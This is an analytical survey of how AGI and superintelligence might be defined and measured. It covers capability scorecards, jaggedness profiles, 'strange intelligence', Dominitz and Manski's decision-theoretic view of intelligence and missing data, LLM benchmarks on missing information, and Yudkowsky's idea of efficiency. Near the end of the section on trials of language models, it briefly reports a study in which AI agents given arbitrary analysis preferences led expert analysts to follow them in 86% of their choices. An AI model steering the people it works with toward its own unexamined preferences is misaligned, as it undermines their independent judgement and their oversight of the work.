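Psychological theory doesn't determine which rule is right. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scorecard with taking its list of abilities from a theory that the scorecard's designers can't revise to suit themselves. But the weights, the rule for combining scores and the adaptation of human tests to machines are still the designers' choices, and the paper argues that proponents should disclose them. Hendrycks and colleagues call their equal weights one of many possible configurations.

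The score of a machine that knows a great deal but can't tell when it is wrong depends heavily on which abilities are counted and how their scores are combined. Under the present average, the machine loses 4 points for this fault. If hallucination were counted as an eleventh ability and the scores were combined with a geometric mean, the same machine would score 0.

### Metacognition

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) argues that metacognition is central to wisdom and that AI systems are particularly weak at it. The paper describes wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis alone can't solve. Some of these strategies, such as rules of thumb, deal with the problem directly. Metacognitive strategies, such as intellectual humility and considering other people's perspectives, help a person decide which of the direct strategies to trust.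 For example, a doctor may use the rule of thumb that common symptoms mean a common illness, and metacognition helps her recognize when a patient is unusual enough for the rule to fail.

The paper came out before the ten-ability scorecard, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio is an author of both, but its argument is still a serious criticism of the scorecard. None of the ten abilities is metacognition. Besides the 4 points for hallucination, the closest items are 2 points for probability, 2 for understanding other people's mental states, and 1 for working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback. A system could earn all of these without being able to say how likely its own answers are to be right. For example, it could calculate the odds of a dice game perfectly and still be certain of the false claim that Napoleon won in South Africa.

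A defender could reply that metacognition is a means of doing well at other tasks, so scoring it separately would count the same benefit twice. Someone who checks her algebra makes fewer mistakes, and her mathematics score already reflects that. This argument is reasonable for algebra, where checking can turn a wrong answer into a right one, but it is weaker for facts. If a system has never learned the date of a battle, checking won't produce it, and the best the system can do is say it doesn't know. That raises its score only if the grader gives more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong date.

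### Jagged profiles

Publishing a profile instead of a total might meet the criticism without any dispute over weights. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to do this. A system is jagged if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. The authors express each result as a distance from the human average:

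*z* = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread, and *z* = 1 means one standard deviation above the average. The paper illustrates the method with two Google models on a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. In the competition, the human comparison group averaged 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, which gives *z* = (13.2 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99.

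| Model | Mathematics (*z*) | Visual puzzles (*z*) | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

If human scores follow a normal distribution, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in about the top 3% for mathematics and the bottom 16% for the puzzles. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the model's own *z* values. It fell by about 0.6 from one model to the next because the newer one improved much more at the puzzles than at mathematics. Two tasks are far too few to describe a model, and the numbers are meant only as an illustration.

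A profile shows a weakness that an average would hide, but only if someone has tested for it, so a profile that leaves out metacognition won't show a weakness there. The method works with any list of tasks. The paper discusses lists of cognitive abilities, of practical skills such as coding, and of the work that people actually give to deployed systems.

The index helps even less, because it measures how uneven a system is but not where it is strong or weak. Swapping Gemini 2.5 Pro's two results would leave the index at 1.50, and a system equally bad at everything would have an index of 0.

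The method is also a poor guide to superintelligence. To stop extreme results from dominating, the paper suggests capping every *z* at a limit such as 3. In a normal distribution, about one person in 740 scores above 3, so a gifted student could get the same capped score as a machine that no human could match.

These profiles are partly meant to help users form accurate expectations of a model, so that users know some of its limits whether or not the model can identify them. Their usefulness depends on how detailed they are, a problem that *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) analyses with a simple mathematical model. It represents the truth as an irregular line, for which the AI has the correct values only at scattered points. The AI estimates the values in between as well as possible, but its error tends to be larger further from a known point.

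Users who know only the AI's average quality will encounter more error than they expect, because a random question is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one. If one gap is 1 unit wide and another is 9 units wide, the average gap is 5 units wide. But nine questions in ten fall in the wider gap, so the average width across questions is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2 units. A larger AI with more known points would have narrower gaps, but they would still be uneven.

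The paper also considers a calibrated user, who can take account of the uncertainty at the place where a question falls. Such a user can accept an answer near a known point and check one from the middle of a gap. A profile with a row for history doesn't allow this. It may show that the system gets 90% of history questions right, but not whether a given answer is among the other 10%.

### Strange intelligence

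A profile still assumes that an evaluator can divide intelligence into the right categories. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to this assumption as well as to a total score. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence by success at goals across environments. They conclude that intelligence has no single scale, because there are enormously many goals and environments, and no one can list and weight them without making arbitrary choices. If one model of intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give it a very different score, as with GPT-5's 57 and 0.

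They also think "human level" is a poor reference point. People once saw mastering chess as a high point of human intellect, but stopped when machines mastered it. The standard also favours what our species is good at. People learn languages easily, but they are bad at abstract logic and can't communicate with dolphins by echolocation. Judging people by how well they perform in a dolphin's environment would be as unfair as entering a self-driving car in a chess tournament.

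Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence can be far better than people at some things and worse at others, and within a single field it can combine great insight with errors that hardly anyone would make. For example, image classifiers can identify objects in a huge range of conditions, but a change too small for people to notice can make them mislabel a picture.

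Odd failures on a few tasks don't show that a machine lacks general intelligence, although critics often take such mistakes as proof that a classifier understands nothing. People have their own blind spots, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from these that people lack general intelligence. A classifier's mistakes follow a nonhuman pattern. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers respond consistently to features of the data that people can't see.

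Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, a high score may go along with a wider set of abilities, but that correlation is based only on humans, so a machine that solves the test's puzzles may have none of the other abilities.

This is a good argument against relying on one test, but it applies less to the ten-ability scorecard, which tests each ability separately. There is also some evidence that abilities rise together in machines. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found strong correlations between many AI capabilities and the amount of computing used in training. If abilities do rise together, a single number loses less information than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest, at least when comparing systems of similar design. It still hides specific weaknesses, such as the zeros for memory storage.

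Chilson and Schwitzgebel's defence of odd failures covers only failures on one task or a small range of tasks. Hallucination can happen in any subject, so it is harder to dismiss as a blind spot. Their comparison with optical illusions also leaves out that people can learn when not to trust their eyes, such as when a straight stick looks bent in water. A machine that couldn't learn when not to trust its own answers might still be highly intelligent by their definition, but it would be harder to use safely.

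How much the odd failures matter depends on the job. The essay *On Jaggedness* points out that a single correct proof solves a mathematical problem, so the system's best performance is what counts for such work. A chatbot that talks to millions of people has to be judged more by its worst performance, because one conversation can do irreversible harm. Strange intelligence makes the second job especially difficult. We can usually trust a colleague who answers hard questions in a field correctly to answer the easy ones too, but a strange system may get them wrong.

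### Superintelligence without a single scale

Even without a single scale, a system that is better than another at everything ranks higher whatever positive weights one chooses. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models firms that can employ people and AI, defines superintelligence in this way. Each person or AI has a profile, with numbers for competence in various domains and one for coordination. The convex hull of human capabilities is the set of all average profiles that a firm can reach by employing only people. An AI inside this set is a "minimal AGI", and an AI that dominates the set is superintelligent.

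For example, suppose there are only chemists, who score 8 in chemistry and 2 in diplomacy, and diplomats, who score 2 and 8. If we ignore coordination, a firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both. An AI that scored 9 in both would dominate every possible firm. One that scored 6 in both would beat the mixed firm but trail the chemists in chemistry. An AI that scored 9 in chemistry and 1 in diplomacy would lie outside the human set without dominating it, so it would be neither a minimal AGI nor superintelligent. A strange intelligence would probably fall into this category.

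Unlike an average, this definition needs no weights, but someone still has to choose the domains. A machine that knows a great deal but is worse than people at recognizing the limits of its knowledge can qualify as superintelligent only if that ability is left off the list.

It also makes superintelligence harder to reach. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages over even extremely capable machines for as long as human and machine architectures differ. They would drop the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They also repeat the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that anyone who waits for AI to resemble people before preparing for superintelligence may be caught off guard.

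### Learning new skills

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the first ARC puzzles, proposed a different measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, he complained that AI research moved back and forth between defining intelligence as success at specific tasks and defining it as adaptability. He defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had.

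This is because developers can raise a system's skill by training it on more data. Suppose two systems both win 90% of their games at a new board game, one after ten practice games and the other after ten thousand. They get the same score on a test of skill, but the faster learner scores far higher on Chollet's measure. The ten-ability scorecard includes some of this learning efficiency under on-the-spot reasoning and memory storage, but it mostly measures what a system can already do.

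In ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's puzzles, the player must work out for itself what to do in interactive environments, all of which people can solve.

Tools make test scores harder to interpret. In their paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues point out that calculators, search engines and other tools could substantially change how well both models and people perform. They suggest that testing a model together with its tools may reveal things that testing it alone does not. Hendrycks and colleagues would have reason to suspect a contortion whenever the tools made up for a poor memory. But few people would call a person less intelligent for using a notebook to solve a puzzle.

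A test such as ARC-AGI-3 rewards some awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, because a player that doesn't know the rules has to act in ways that reveal them. But the test doesn't show whether the player can judge its own answers on other subjects. A system could learn every game in a few moves and still describe Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, which never happened.

### Whether a rough scale is enough

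Defenders of scorecards can accept much of this and still find a rough scale useful. Genewein and colleagues expect uneven progress across concrete tasks but see no need for exact thresholds. *Levels of AGI* also lets people place rival definitions on a common scale. Morris and colleagues put Legg's early definition of AGI at the Competent level and OpenAI's at the Exceptional level, so two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived can see that they mean different things.

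*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later proposal from Google DeepMind, argues that without an empirical measure, researchers struggle to communicate progress and policymakers struggle to write effective rules. Forecasters have a similar need, because a forecast is hard to check unless its author specifies the target. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several targets that forecasters use, including parity with a well-educated adult, the automation of AI research and large effects on the economy.

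The rough scale is good enough for some comparisons. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. Anyone who only wants to know whether models improved between 2023 and 2025 can ignore the dispute over weights.

Predicting when a system will reach a threshold is harder. The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years. If it kept rising at that rate, the remaining 43 points would take about three and a half years, and a model would reach 100 in early 2029. But the memory storage score was 0 for both models, so extending its trend gives no date. Two models are too few for a serious forecast, but adding more wouldn't solve this problem, because a total can keep rising for years while one necessary ability doesn't improve.

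Policy has the opposite problem, since a system can become dangerous long before its total score is high. Hendrycks and colleagues say that an AI able to create a pandemic pathogen or attack critical infrastructure could arrive before AGI. Morris and colleagues make a related point about the order in which abilities develop, using the example of a system that becomes strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. A regulator who looked only at a system's overall level would have little warning of either case.

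## Intelligence as a realistic view of what is unknown

The mechanic who listed three possible causes made his mistake before he gave any of them a probability. Dominitz and Manski think intelligence matters most at this early stage. In their paper on superintelligence, first written in September 2025 and revised in May 2026, they suggest regarding intelligence as a general ability to specify a realistic state space. The state space is the set of ways the world might be that a decision maker considers.

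The term comes from decision theory, which economists and statisticians use to analyse choices under uncertainty. A decision maker, who may be a person or a machine, has a set of possible actions and a set of possible states. She knows the payoff of every action in every state, but not which state is true. Her first step is to discard dominated actions. An action is dominated if another one does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Usually several actions remain, and no rule for choosing among them works best in every state.

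Dominitz and Manski consider other places in this scheme where intelligence might lie. They reject skill at calculating payoffs, because people have always built devices to calculate for them, and an abacus isn't more intelligent than its user. They also leave out preferences, which decision theory takes as given. Overlooking an available action might show a lack of intelligence, but only if the decision maker could have considered it without effort or expense. That leaves the state space, and abstract decision theory offers no guidance on how to specify it.

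### Incredible certitude and nihilism

A state space can be too small or too large. Manski calls the first fault incredible certitude, a strong belief without a credible foundation. In the extreme case, the decision maker considers only one state possible. The opposite fault is nihilism, in which she ignores credible information and still treats states as possible that it would have let her rule out.

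Manski has criticised incredible certitude in economic policy for years, because analysts routinely publish exact predictions and seldom say how uncertain they are. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) lists the forms he has identified. One is "dueling certitudes", where researchers start from different assumptions and publish contradictory predictions. Each prediction looks precise, and a reader who sees only one cannot tell how much it depends on the assumptions.

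Both faults distort the choice of action. If the decision maker leaves out the states in which a good action would do best, that action can look dominated. If she includes states that can't occur, she may keep considering an action that would do well only in one of them.

### Why a larger sample does not help

Dominitz and Manski apply their definition to identification problems, which are problems of inference that don't diminish as the sample grows. The main example is missing data. In July 2025 the household response rate of the US Current Population Survey was 67.1%, and recent American election polls often have response rates below 2%. In medicine some data are always missing, because researchers can't observe what treatment A would have done for a patient who received treatment B.

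Suppose a pollster samples 1,000 voters. Of these, 60% respond, and 55% of the respondents favour a candidate. The pollster then has 330 known supporters and 400 voters whose views are unknown. Overall support is

0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × *g*,

where *g* is the share of non-respondents who favour the candidate. If *g* is 0, support is 33%, and if *g* is 1, support is 73%. The range is always as wide as the share of people who didn't respond, here 40 points.

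Sampling 100,000 voters would cut the usual margin of error among respondents from about 4 points to 0.4. But at the same response rate, the views of 40,000 voters would be unknown, and support could still be anywhere from 33% to 73%. Answers from non-respondents would narrow that range. If the pollster persuaded half of them to answer, and 45% of those favoured the candidate, the range would be 42% to 62%.

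The other remedy is to make an assumption, most often that data are missing at random, which here means that non-respondents are like respondents. Then *g* is 55% and overall support is exactly 55%. A weaker assumption limits how far the two groups can differ. If their support differs by up to 10 points, overall support lies between 51% and 59%. If it differs by up to 20 points, the range is 47% to 63%. A majority is certain only if the assumed limit is below 12.5 points.

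Econometricians call a quantity partially identified when data and assumptions confine it to a range but not to a single value. Dominitz and Manski treat this range as the state space. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make it less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Dominitz and Manski recommend trying a series of assumptions, from weak to strong or the reverse, to see how much each one contributes.

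Dominitz and Manski examined a May 2024 poll in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people sampled had responded. With no assumption about the non-respondents, his support lay between 0.7% and 99.4%. If they were like the respondents, it was 54.4%. Dominitz and Manski call the single figure "incredible certitude". In their view, the huge range isn't necessarily nihilistic if researchers understand little about why people don't respond. To justify a narrower range, pollsters would need both follow-up studies of non-respondents and analysis of election results. Old polls are a guide only if elections haven't changed much since.

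### Choosing within the range

Once she has a range, the decision maker still has to act. Dominitz and Manski discuss three rules:

- The Bayesian rule gives each state a probability and picks the action with the highest average payoff.
- Maximin picks the action whose worst payoff is highest.
- Minimax regret picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. The regret of an action in a given state is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state.

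Suppose that acting yields the candidate's support minus 0.5, and not acting yields 0. If support is between 33% and 73%, acting yields between −0.17 and 0.23. Under maximin, the decision maker compares the worst outcomes, −0.17 for acting and 0 for not acting, so she should not act. Under minimax regret, she should act, because her maximum regret is 0.17 if she acts (when support is 33%) and 0.23 if she doesn't (when support is 73%). The Bayesian acts if she expects more than 42.5% of the non-respondents to favour the candidate.

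| Assumption about non-respondents | Support | Payoff from acting | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% to 73% | −0.17 to 0.23 | don't act | act |
| Within 20 points of respondents | 47% to 63% | −0.03 to 0.13 | don't act | act |
| Within 10 points | 51% to 59% | 0.01 to 0.09 | act | act |
| Same as respondents | 55% | 0.05 | act | act |

When support is certain to be above 50%, not acting is dominated. If someone has good grounds only for the 20-point limit but assumes that support is exactly 55%, she will wrongly discard the option of not acting. If someone has good grounds for the 10-point limit but insists on the full range and follows maximin, she will turn down a bet that she can't lose.

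The statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret in 1951 because he found maximin too pessimistic. Dominitz and Manski find minimax regret appealing too, but they don't claim that any of the three rules is more intelligent than the others.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can object that nobody needs a sharp line between possible and impossible states, because she can give every value of *g* some probability, however small. AIXI does something similar when it gives every computable environment a starting weight. On this view, incredible certitude means assigning a probability of 1 without good grounds, and nihilism means using a distribution that ignores evidence.

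A Bayesian method can also give a range of answers instead of a single number. In *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, Bellot and Dhir (2026) start from a prior, which is the set of probabilities held before seeing any data. If each variable under study has finitely many values, their prior rules out no causal explanation of those variables. They prove that as data accumulate, the answers that still have some probability converge on exactly the range that the data allow.

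Within that range, no number of extra responses will change a Bayesian's probabilities for *g* if her beliefs about non-respondents don't depend on what respondents say. Suppose one Bayesian expects 35% of non-respondents to favour the candidate, which puts overall support at 47%, and another expects 55%, which puts it at 55%. The first won't act and the second will, and a million more responses at the same response rate won't make them agree. Dominitz and Manski object that there is often little credible basis for choosing a prior, and they count choosing one anyway as incredible certitude.

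The Bayesian can answer that people have to decide, and that deciding without a prior is harder than it looks. In this example, a person following minimax regret acts whenever the midpoint of the range is above 50%. With no assumption about the non-respondents, the midpoint is 53%, the figure a Bayesian would reach if she expected half of them to favour the candidate. A person who follows minimax regret therefore acts as if *g* were 50%, whether or not she has any reason to believe it.

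This is a good defence of using probabilities to make a decision, but a weaker defence of reporting only the result. A reader who sees "55%" can't tell that it includes a guess about 40% of the voters, while one who sees the ranges and their assumptions can substitute her own guess. Checking calibration against election results might eventually show which Bayesian had the better prior for polls, but we can't directly check predictions about a treatment the patient never received.

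### What "realistic" means

Dominitz and Manski admit that they haven't defined their central words. They write that simply telling an intelligent decision maker to choose a credible or realistic state space is "meaningless per se", because it only moves the vagueness from "intelligence" to "credible" and "realistic". Manski once looked up "credible" in the *Oxford English Dictionary* and found it defined as "believable", which was in turn defined as "credible".

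Defining intelligence as a realistic view of what is unknown leaves a serious gap if "realistic" is not explained. Suppose one pollster reports 47% to 63% and another reports 51% to 59%. Nobody can say which of them is more intelligent without knowing what "realistic" means, and the election result may not settle the question because it may well fall inside both ranges.

Dominitz and Manski returned to the problem in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (November 2026). They call their earlier guidance "too loose" and drop the rule that a state must be either possible or impossible. Borrowing a term from fuzzy set theory, they give each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, the degrees don't have to add up to 1, so a decision maker can take one state more seriously without taking the others less seriously.

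To apply minimax regret, she multiplies the regret in each state by the state's degree of membership. Suppose she suspects that the candidate's supporters were more willing to respond to the poll. She gives full membership to levels of support from 33% to 55% and half membership to higher levels. Her largest weighted regret from acting is still 0.17, but her largest from not acting falls from 0.23 to 0.115, so she no longer acts.

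The new version also allows a residual state, a catch-all for possibilities nobody has described. The poll doesn't need one, because support must be between 0% and 100%, but climate policy does. Manski and others had earlier compared policies by assuming that one of six climate models was correct, and he and Dominitz now say that assumption is unjustified. They set limits on how much better or worse one action could do than another in the residual state, without assigning a probability to what would happen there.

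For example, suppose that across the known models the maximum weighted regret is 2 for a gradual cut in emissions and 3 for a rapid cut. Minimax regret then favours the gradual cut. Suppose we add a residual state with a membership of 0.1, in which the gradual cut is never better than the rapid one and could be worse by up to 40. The gradual cut's maximum weighted regret rises to 4, while the rapid cut's stays at 3, so minimax regret now favours the rapid cut. The mechanic could treat his "something else" in the same way if he could say how badly a wrong repair might turn out.

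How far this departs from Bayesian theory depends on the decision rule. If the decision maker weights payoffs by membership and adds them up, she can usually divide by the total membership to get ordinary probabilities, as Dominitz and Manski acknowledge. With minimax regret, the two approaches do differ. A Bayesian could still interpret membership as the probability that a state is possible. Dominitz and Manski decline this interpretation because they want a theory for people who can't form credible probabilities. But someone who can't give a state a probability may not find it any easier to give it a membership of 0.5, and Dominitz and Manski concede that the residual state may be especially hard. They plan to ask real decision makers whether the idea is useful. Until then, it remains unclear which degrees of membership are realistic, just as it was unclear which states were.

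### Why Dominitz and Manski doubt machine learning

Dominitz and Manski would call a machine superhuman if it handled missing data better than people do, and superintelligent if it somehow solved the problem. They see no sign that current machine-learning systems are on course to do either. They base this on their reading of published research and didn't test any systems themselves.

They found that machine learning researchers deal with missing data much as social scientists usually do, by deleting incomplete cases, giving more weight to some of the remaining ones, or filling the gaps with constructed values (imputation). They found no use of weak assumptions that lead to a range of estimates. A 2021 survey of the field reported that many researchers find it easiest to treat all missing data as missing at random to some degree. Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data: The Allure of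 Making Stuff Up*, had already criticised imputation as a simple fix for researchers who see missing values as a nuisance.

They don't expect bigger datasets to help either. The statistician Donald Rubin argued in 1977 that researchers can be more confident about non-respondents when they record more background variables, and modern AI systems can use an enormous number of variables. Manski replies that data can be missing at random given a few variables but no longer missing at random once researchers add another. The assumption that data are missing at random can fail for wages, for example, because people accept a job only if the wage exceeds some personal minimum. The wages on record may therefore be higher than the offers people refused, even among people with the same age and education.

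Prediction also gets harder as the number of variables grows, a problem statisticians call the curse of dimensionality. Some proponents of deep learning believe that deep learning has overcome this problem. Dominitz and Manski reply that its success depends on another assumption, that the relationship to be learned breaks down into simple parts, each involving only a few variables.

Dominitz and Manski think the same difficulty goes well beyond surveys. A doctor who applies the results of a trial to a different group of patients needs an assumption that connects the two groups. They conjecture that more computing and data won't settle which climate model is right, because scientists have only one climate history and several models fit it reasonably well. They don't rule out that an AI will some day find an approach no one can now imagine, but they "firmly believe" that the present path won't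 lead to one.

Their literature review missed machine-learning work on producing ranges. Bellot and Dhir trained a model to do this, and they cite earlier work from 2021 and 2022. In one of their tests, the correct range has the same form as the poll's: the lower limit is the known cases, and the upper limit is the known cases plus all the unknown ones. Across problems with two yes-or-no variables, the model's ranges had at least 99% coverage. With 100 data points, the model took about 9 milliseconds, while an older method took more than a second.

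But calculating a range from given assumptions is easier than finding credible assumptions, and the doubts about machines concern the second task. Here the evidence gives Dominitz and Manski more support. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested pretrained models for estimating causal effects on the same simulated worlds while changing which variables the models could see. No model did best in every situation. The most accurate ranges came from a general-purpose prediction model that the researchers had combined with an explicit procedure for each situation.

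AI might also help by supplying the different kind of data that an identification problem requires. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) describes a method in which a language model extracts evaluations from written text, and researchers use these to narrow the range for the missing outcomes. The method allows for evaluations that are biased or even pure noise. The researchers, rather than the model, judge which assumptions are credible.

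### Trials of language models

In some problems, fixed rules determine the realistic range, so the vagueness of "realistic" doesn't matter. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi et al., 2026) uses medical scoring systems with such rules. One, CHADS₂, estimates stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat. It gives 2 points for a previous stroke and 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more. A total of 2 means high risk.

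If a doctor knows only that a patient is 80 and has heart failure, the total is at least 2, which is the threshold for high risk, so the patient is at high risk whatever the missing facts are. If she knows only that the patient is 80, the total could be anything from 1 to 6, and she can't yet tell whether the patient is at high risk. The poll example works the same way, with a threshold of 50%.

Watanabe and colleagues tested eight models, each only on the scoring systems it had explained correctly. With complete information, the models were almost always right. When the missing facts could change the answer, correct responses to a plain prompt ranged from 11% for GPT-5.2 to 64% for Llama 4 Maverick. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and encouraged the models to say "unable to determine" raised these figures to 57% and 86%. But Llama also declined to answer more often when it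 had enough information, and its accuracy on those cases fell from 81% to 62%.

A physician classified 125 errors and attributed 82% to models assuming plausible values for missing facts, which is incredible certitude on a small scale. Another 14% were closer to nihilism, because the models declined to judge, or assumed something worse to be safe, merely because information was missing. The test used only 94 cases, and the researchers assumed, without testing anyone, that people would score 100%, so it doesn't show how far the models are behind actual doctors.

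Surveys provide evidence closer to the poll. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often confidence intervals contained the true figure after a language model filled in missing answers. In one set of tests, the five models' intervals contained it between 54% and 76% of the time, while dropping the incomplete cases gave 96%. The models' intervals were also typically narrower, which made the estimates look more precise than their accuracy justified. *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026) reports that filling gaps is hardest when data are not missing at random, which is the case that worries Dominitz and Manski most.

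A correct answer isn't good evidence that a model recognises when it lacks information. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) removed facts from questions about cause and effect until nobody could calculate the answers. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, the level of chance, but it hardly changed. The models seem to have relied on shortcuts in the questions.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested the newest models in these trials, 11 in all, including GPT-6 Astra. One task was to write a program that predicts how likely a child is to come to harm if a welfare agency takes no action on a report. The records include children the agency helped, some of whom were safe only because of that help. A program that learns from all the records will therefore underestimate the danger to similar children who get no help.

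Without a hint, the six older models never dealt with the problem in their programs for this task. The five newer models did in 23% of their responses for child welfare, 2% for healthcare and 78% for employment. In 57% of their child-welfare responses, the newer models mentioned the problem but didn't fix it in the program. When the prompt stated the quantity to predict, the necessary assumption and the procedure, success rose to 99–100% across the study. For the newer models, a simple description of how past decisions affect outcomes was almost always enough.

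That is a big improvement, and it suggests that some of the failures reflect what models do unprompted rather than what they can do. But Zhang and Coston's standard for success is lower than Dominitz and Manski's. A program passed if, for example, it learned only from children who had received no help. This works only if those children are like the ones who did receive help, after accounting for the recorded facts. That is another version of the missing-at-random assumption, so a model could get full marks and still show incredible certitude.

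Human review may not catch the mistake. Dominitz and Manski warn that people may rely too much on machine assistants. Zhang and Coston cite a randomized study in which researchers gave AI agents arbitrary preferences about how to analyse data, and expert analysts working with the agents followed those preferences in 86% of their choices.

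## Superintelligence as the absence of errors a person could predict

Dominitz and Manski want a machine to take a realistic view of the unknown, but they haven't managed to define "realistic". Yudkowsky's approach doesn't need the word. He compares the machine with a particular observer and asks whether that observer could have predicted the machine's mistakes.

The terms come from Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which he wrote many of the articles on advanced AI. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient relative to you, in some domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. Epistemic efficiency means that you can't predict in which direction the agent's estimates will err. Instrumental efficiency means that you can't think of a plan that would serve the agent's own goals better than the one it picks. An agent efficient in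 both respects, relative to all of humanity and in every domain, would be "almost surely superintelligent".

### Estimates and stock prices

Yudkowsky's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. Dividing the mass of the Sun's hydrogen, roughly 1.5 × 10³⁰ kg, by the mass of one atom gives about 9 × 10⁵⁶. Even a superintelligence may not know the exact number. But a person shouldn't be able to predict that its estimate will probably be 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light. The superintelligence also knows this and can correct for it.

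He compares this with the stock market. According to the efficient markets hypothesis, the price of a heavily traded share already reflects the available information. He thinks that knowing better than a superintelligence is at least as implausible as predicting, without private information, that Microsoft's shares will rise 20% in six months. Prices can still be badly wrong, and they sometimes fall sharply, but people can't reliably predict which ones will fall.

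Arbital recommends the same suspicion of apparent exceptions. Selling options, like selling insurance, can bring in a steady income until a rare event causes a huge loss. If someone has made money this way for years with a simple strategy, it's probably because the loss hasn't happened yet.

### Plans and chess moves

Suppose someone predicts that an AI built only to make paperclips will follow a plan that yields a million of them, and a listener thinks of a plan that seems to yield two million. If the AI is instrumentally efficient relative to the listener, the prediction is probably wrong. If the prediction is right, either the listener's plan has a flaw he missed or the original plan will yield more than it seems to. He can't conclude that the AI will use his plan, because there may be a better one that neither person has thought of.

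For most people, a chess program is already efficient in this sense. If it makes a strange move, an ordinary player should conclude that the move is very good or that the expected move was bad. But according to Arbital, even programs far stronger than any person sometimes make real mistakes, so a grandmaster who claims to have found a better move may be right. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* puts computer chess "somewhere around" efficiency in 2016, because teams of a person and a program were starting to lose to programs alone. The article describes its evidence as thin, and both this judgement and the one about grandmasters are now old.

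A machine can therefore be strongly superhuman without being efficient. If a chess program beats every grandmaster but has a few strange weak spots, people can still recognise some of its moves as wrong. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would call such a machine a strange intelligence.

Corporations fail the test too. Arbital points out that a company's share price often rises as soon as the company dismisses its chief executive or abandons some other mistake. Many investors had known about the mistake for years but couldn't profit from correcting it, so it persisted. This argument holds even if companies are intellects, which Bostrom denies.

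### The zero-expected-error condition

Let X be the true value of some quantity, X̂ the system's estimate, and I everything that the observer knows. The system is epistemically efficient about X, relative to this observer, only if

E[X̂ − X | I] = 0.

The error that the observer expects, averaged over all the possibilities and weighted by their probabilities, is zero. The observer may still be able to predict the error's probable direction. Suppose a share costs $100 and will be worth either $130, with a probability of 40%, or $80, with a probability of 60%. The expected value is 0.4 × 130 + 0.6 × 80 = $100, so the price is efficient. But anyone who knows these odds can predict that the share will probably fall and that the price is certain to be wrong by at least $20.

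The condition limits the average error, but individual errors can still be large, so efficiency is much weaker than omniscience. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in chaotic systems tiny uncertainties grow until prediction fails, and that some of them, such as those from quantum effects, can't be removed. A superintelligence asked about the weather on a given day next year might do little better than quote the seasonal average, but it would still be efficient if nobody else could do better.

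But the formula as it stands is too easy to satisfy, because it applies before the observer has heard the estimate. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) describes an "anti-expert". A machine that looks at a tossed coin and always gives 80% probability to the wrong side would be an example. Before you see its estimate, you expect it to give heads 80% half the time and 20% half the time. That averages 50%, which is your own probability, so its expected error is zero. But once you see that it gives heads 80%, you know that the coin shows tails.

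The estimate itself therefore has to be part of what the observer knows. The stronger condition is

E[X | I, X̂ = x] = x, for every estimate x that the system might give.

After combining the estimate with everything else she knows, the observer has no reason to raise or lower it. The anti-expert fails this condition because the observer would move to 0% on hearing its estimate of 80%.

If we remove I from this formula, it becomes the definition of calibration (with X equal to 1 when a claim is true and 0 when it is false). Efficiency also requires the system to be calibrated within any group of cases the observer can pick out. For example, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated if it rains on 30% of days, but anyone who sees black clouds overhead can improve on that forecast.

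False confidence also makes a system inefficient. If System A, the guesser, presents all 100 of its answers as certain, anyone who knows that 30 were wrong can predict that its confidence will be about 30 points too high. System B, the abstainer, got 5 of its 55 answers wrong, so its confidence would be about 9 points too high. To be efficient, either system would have to give each answer a probability that the observer couldn't improve.

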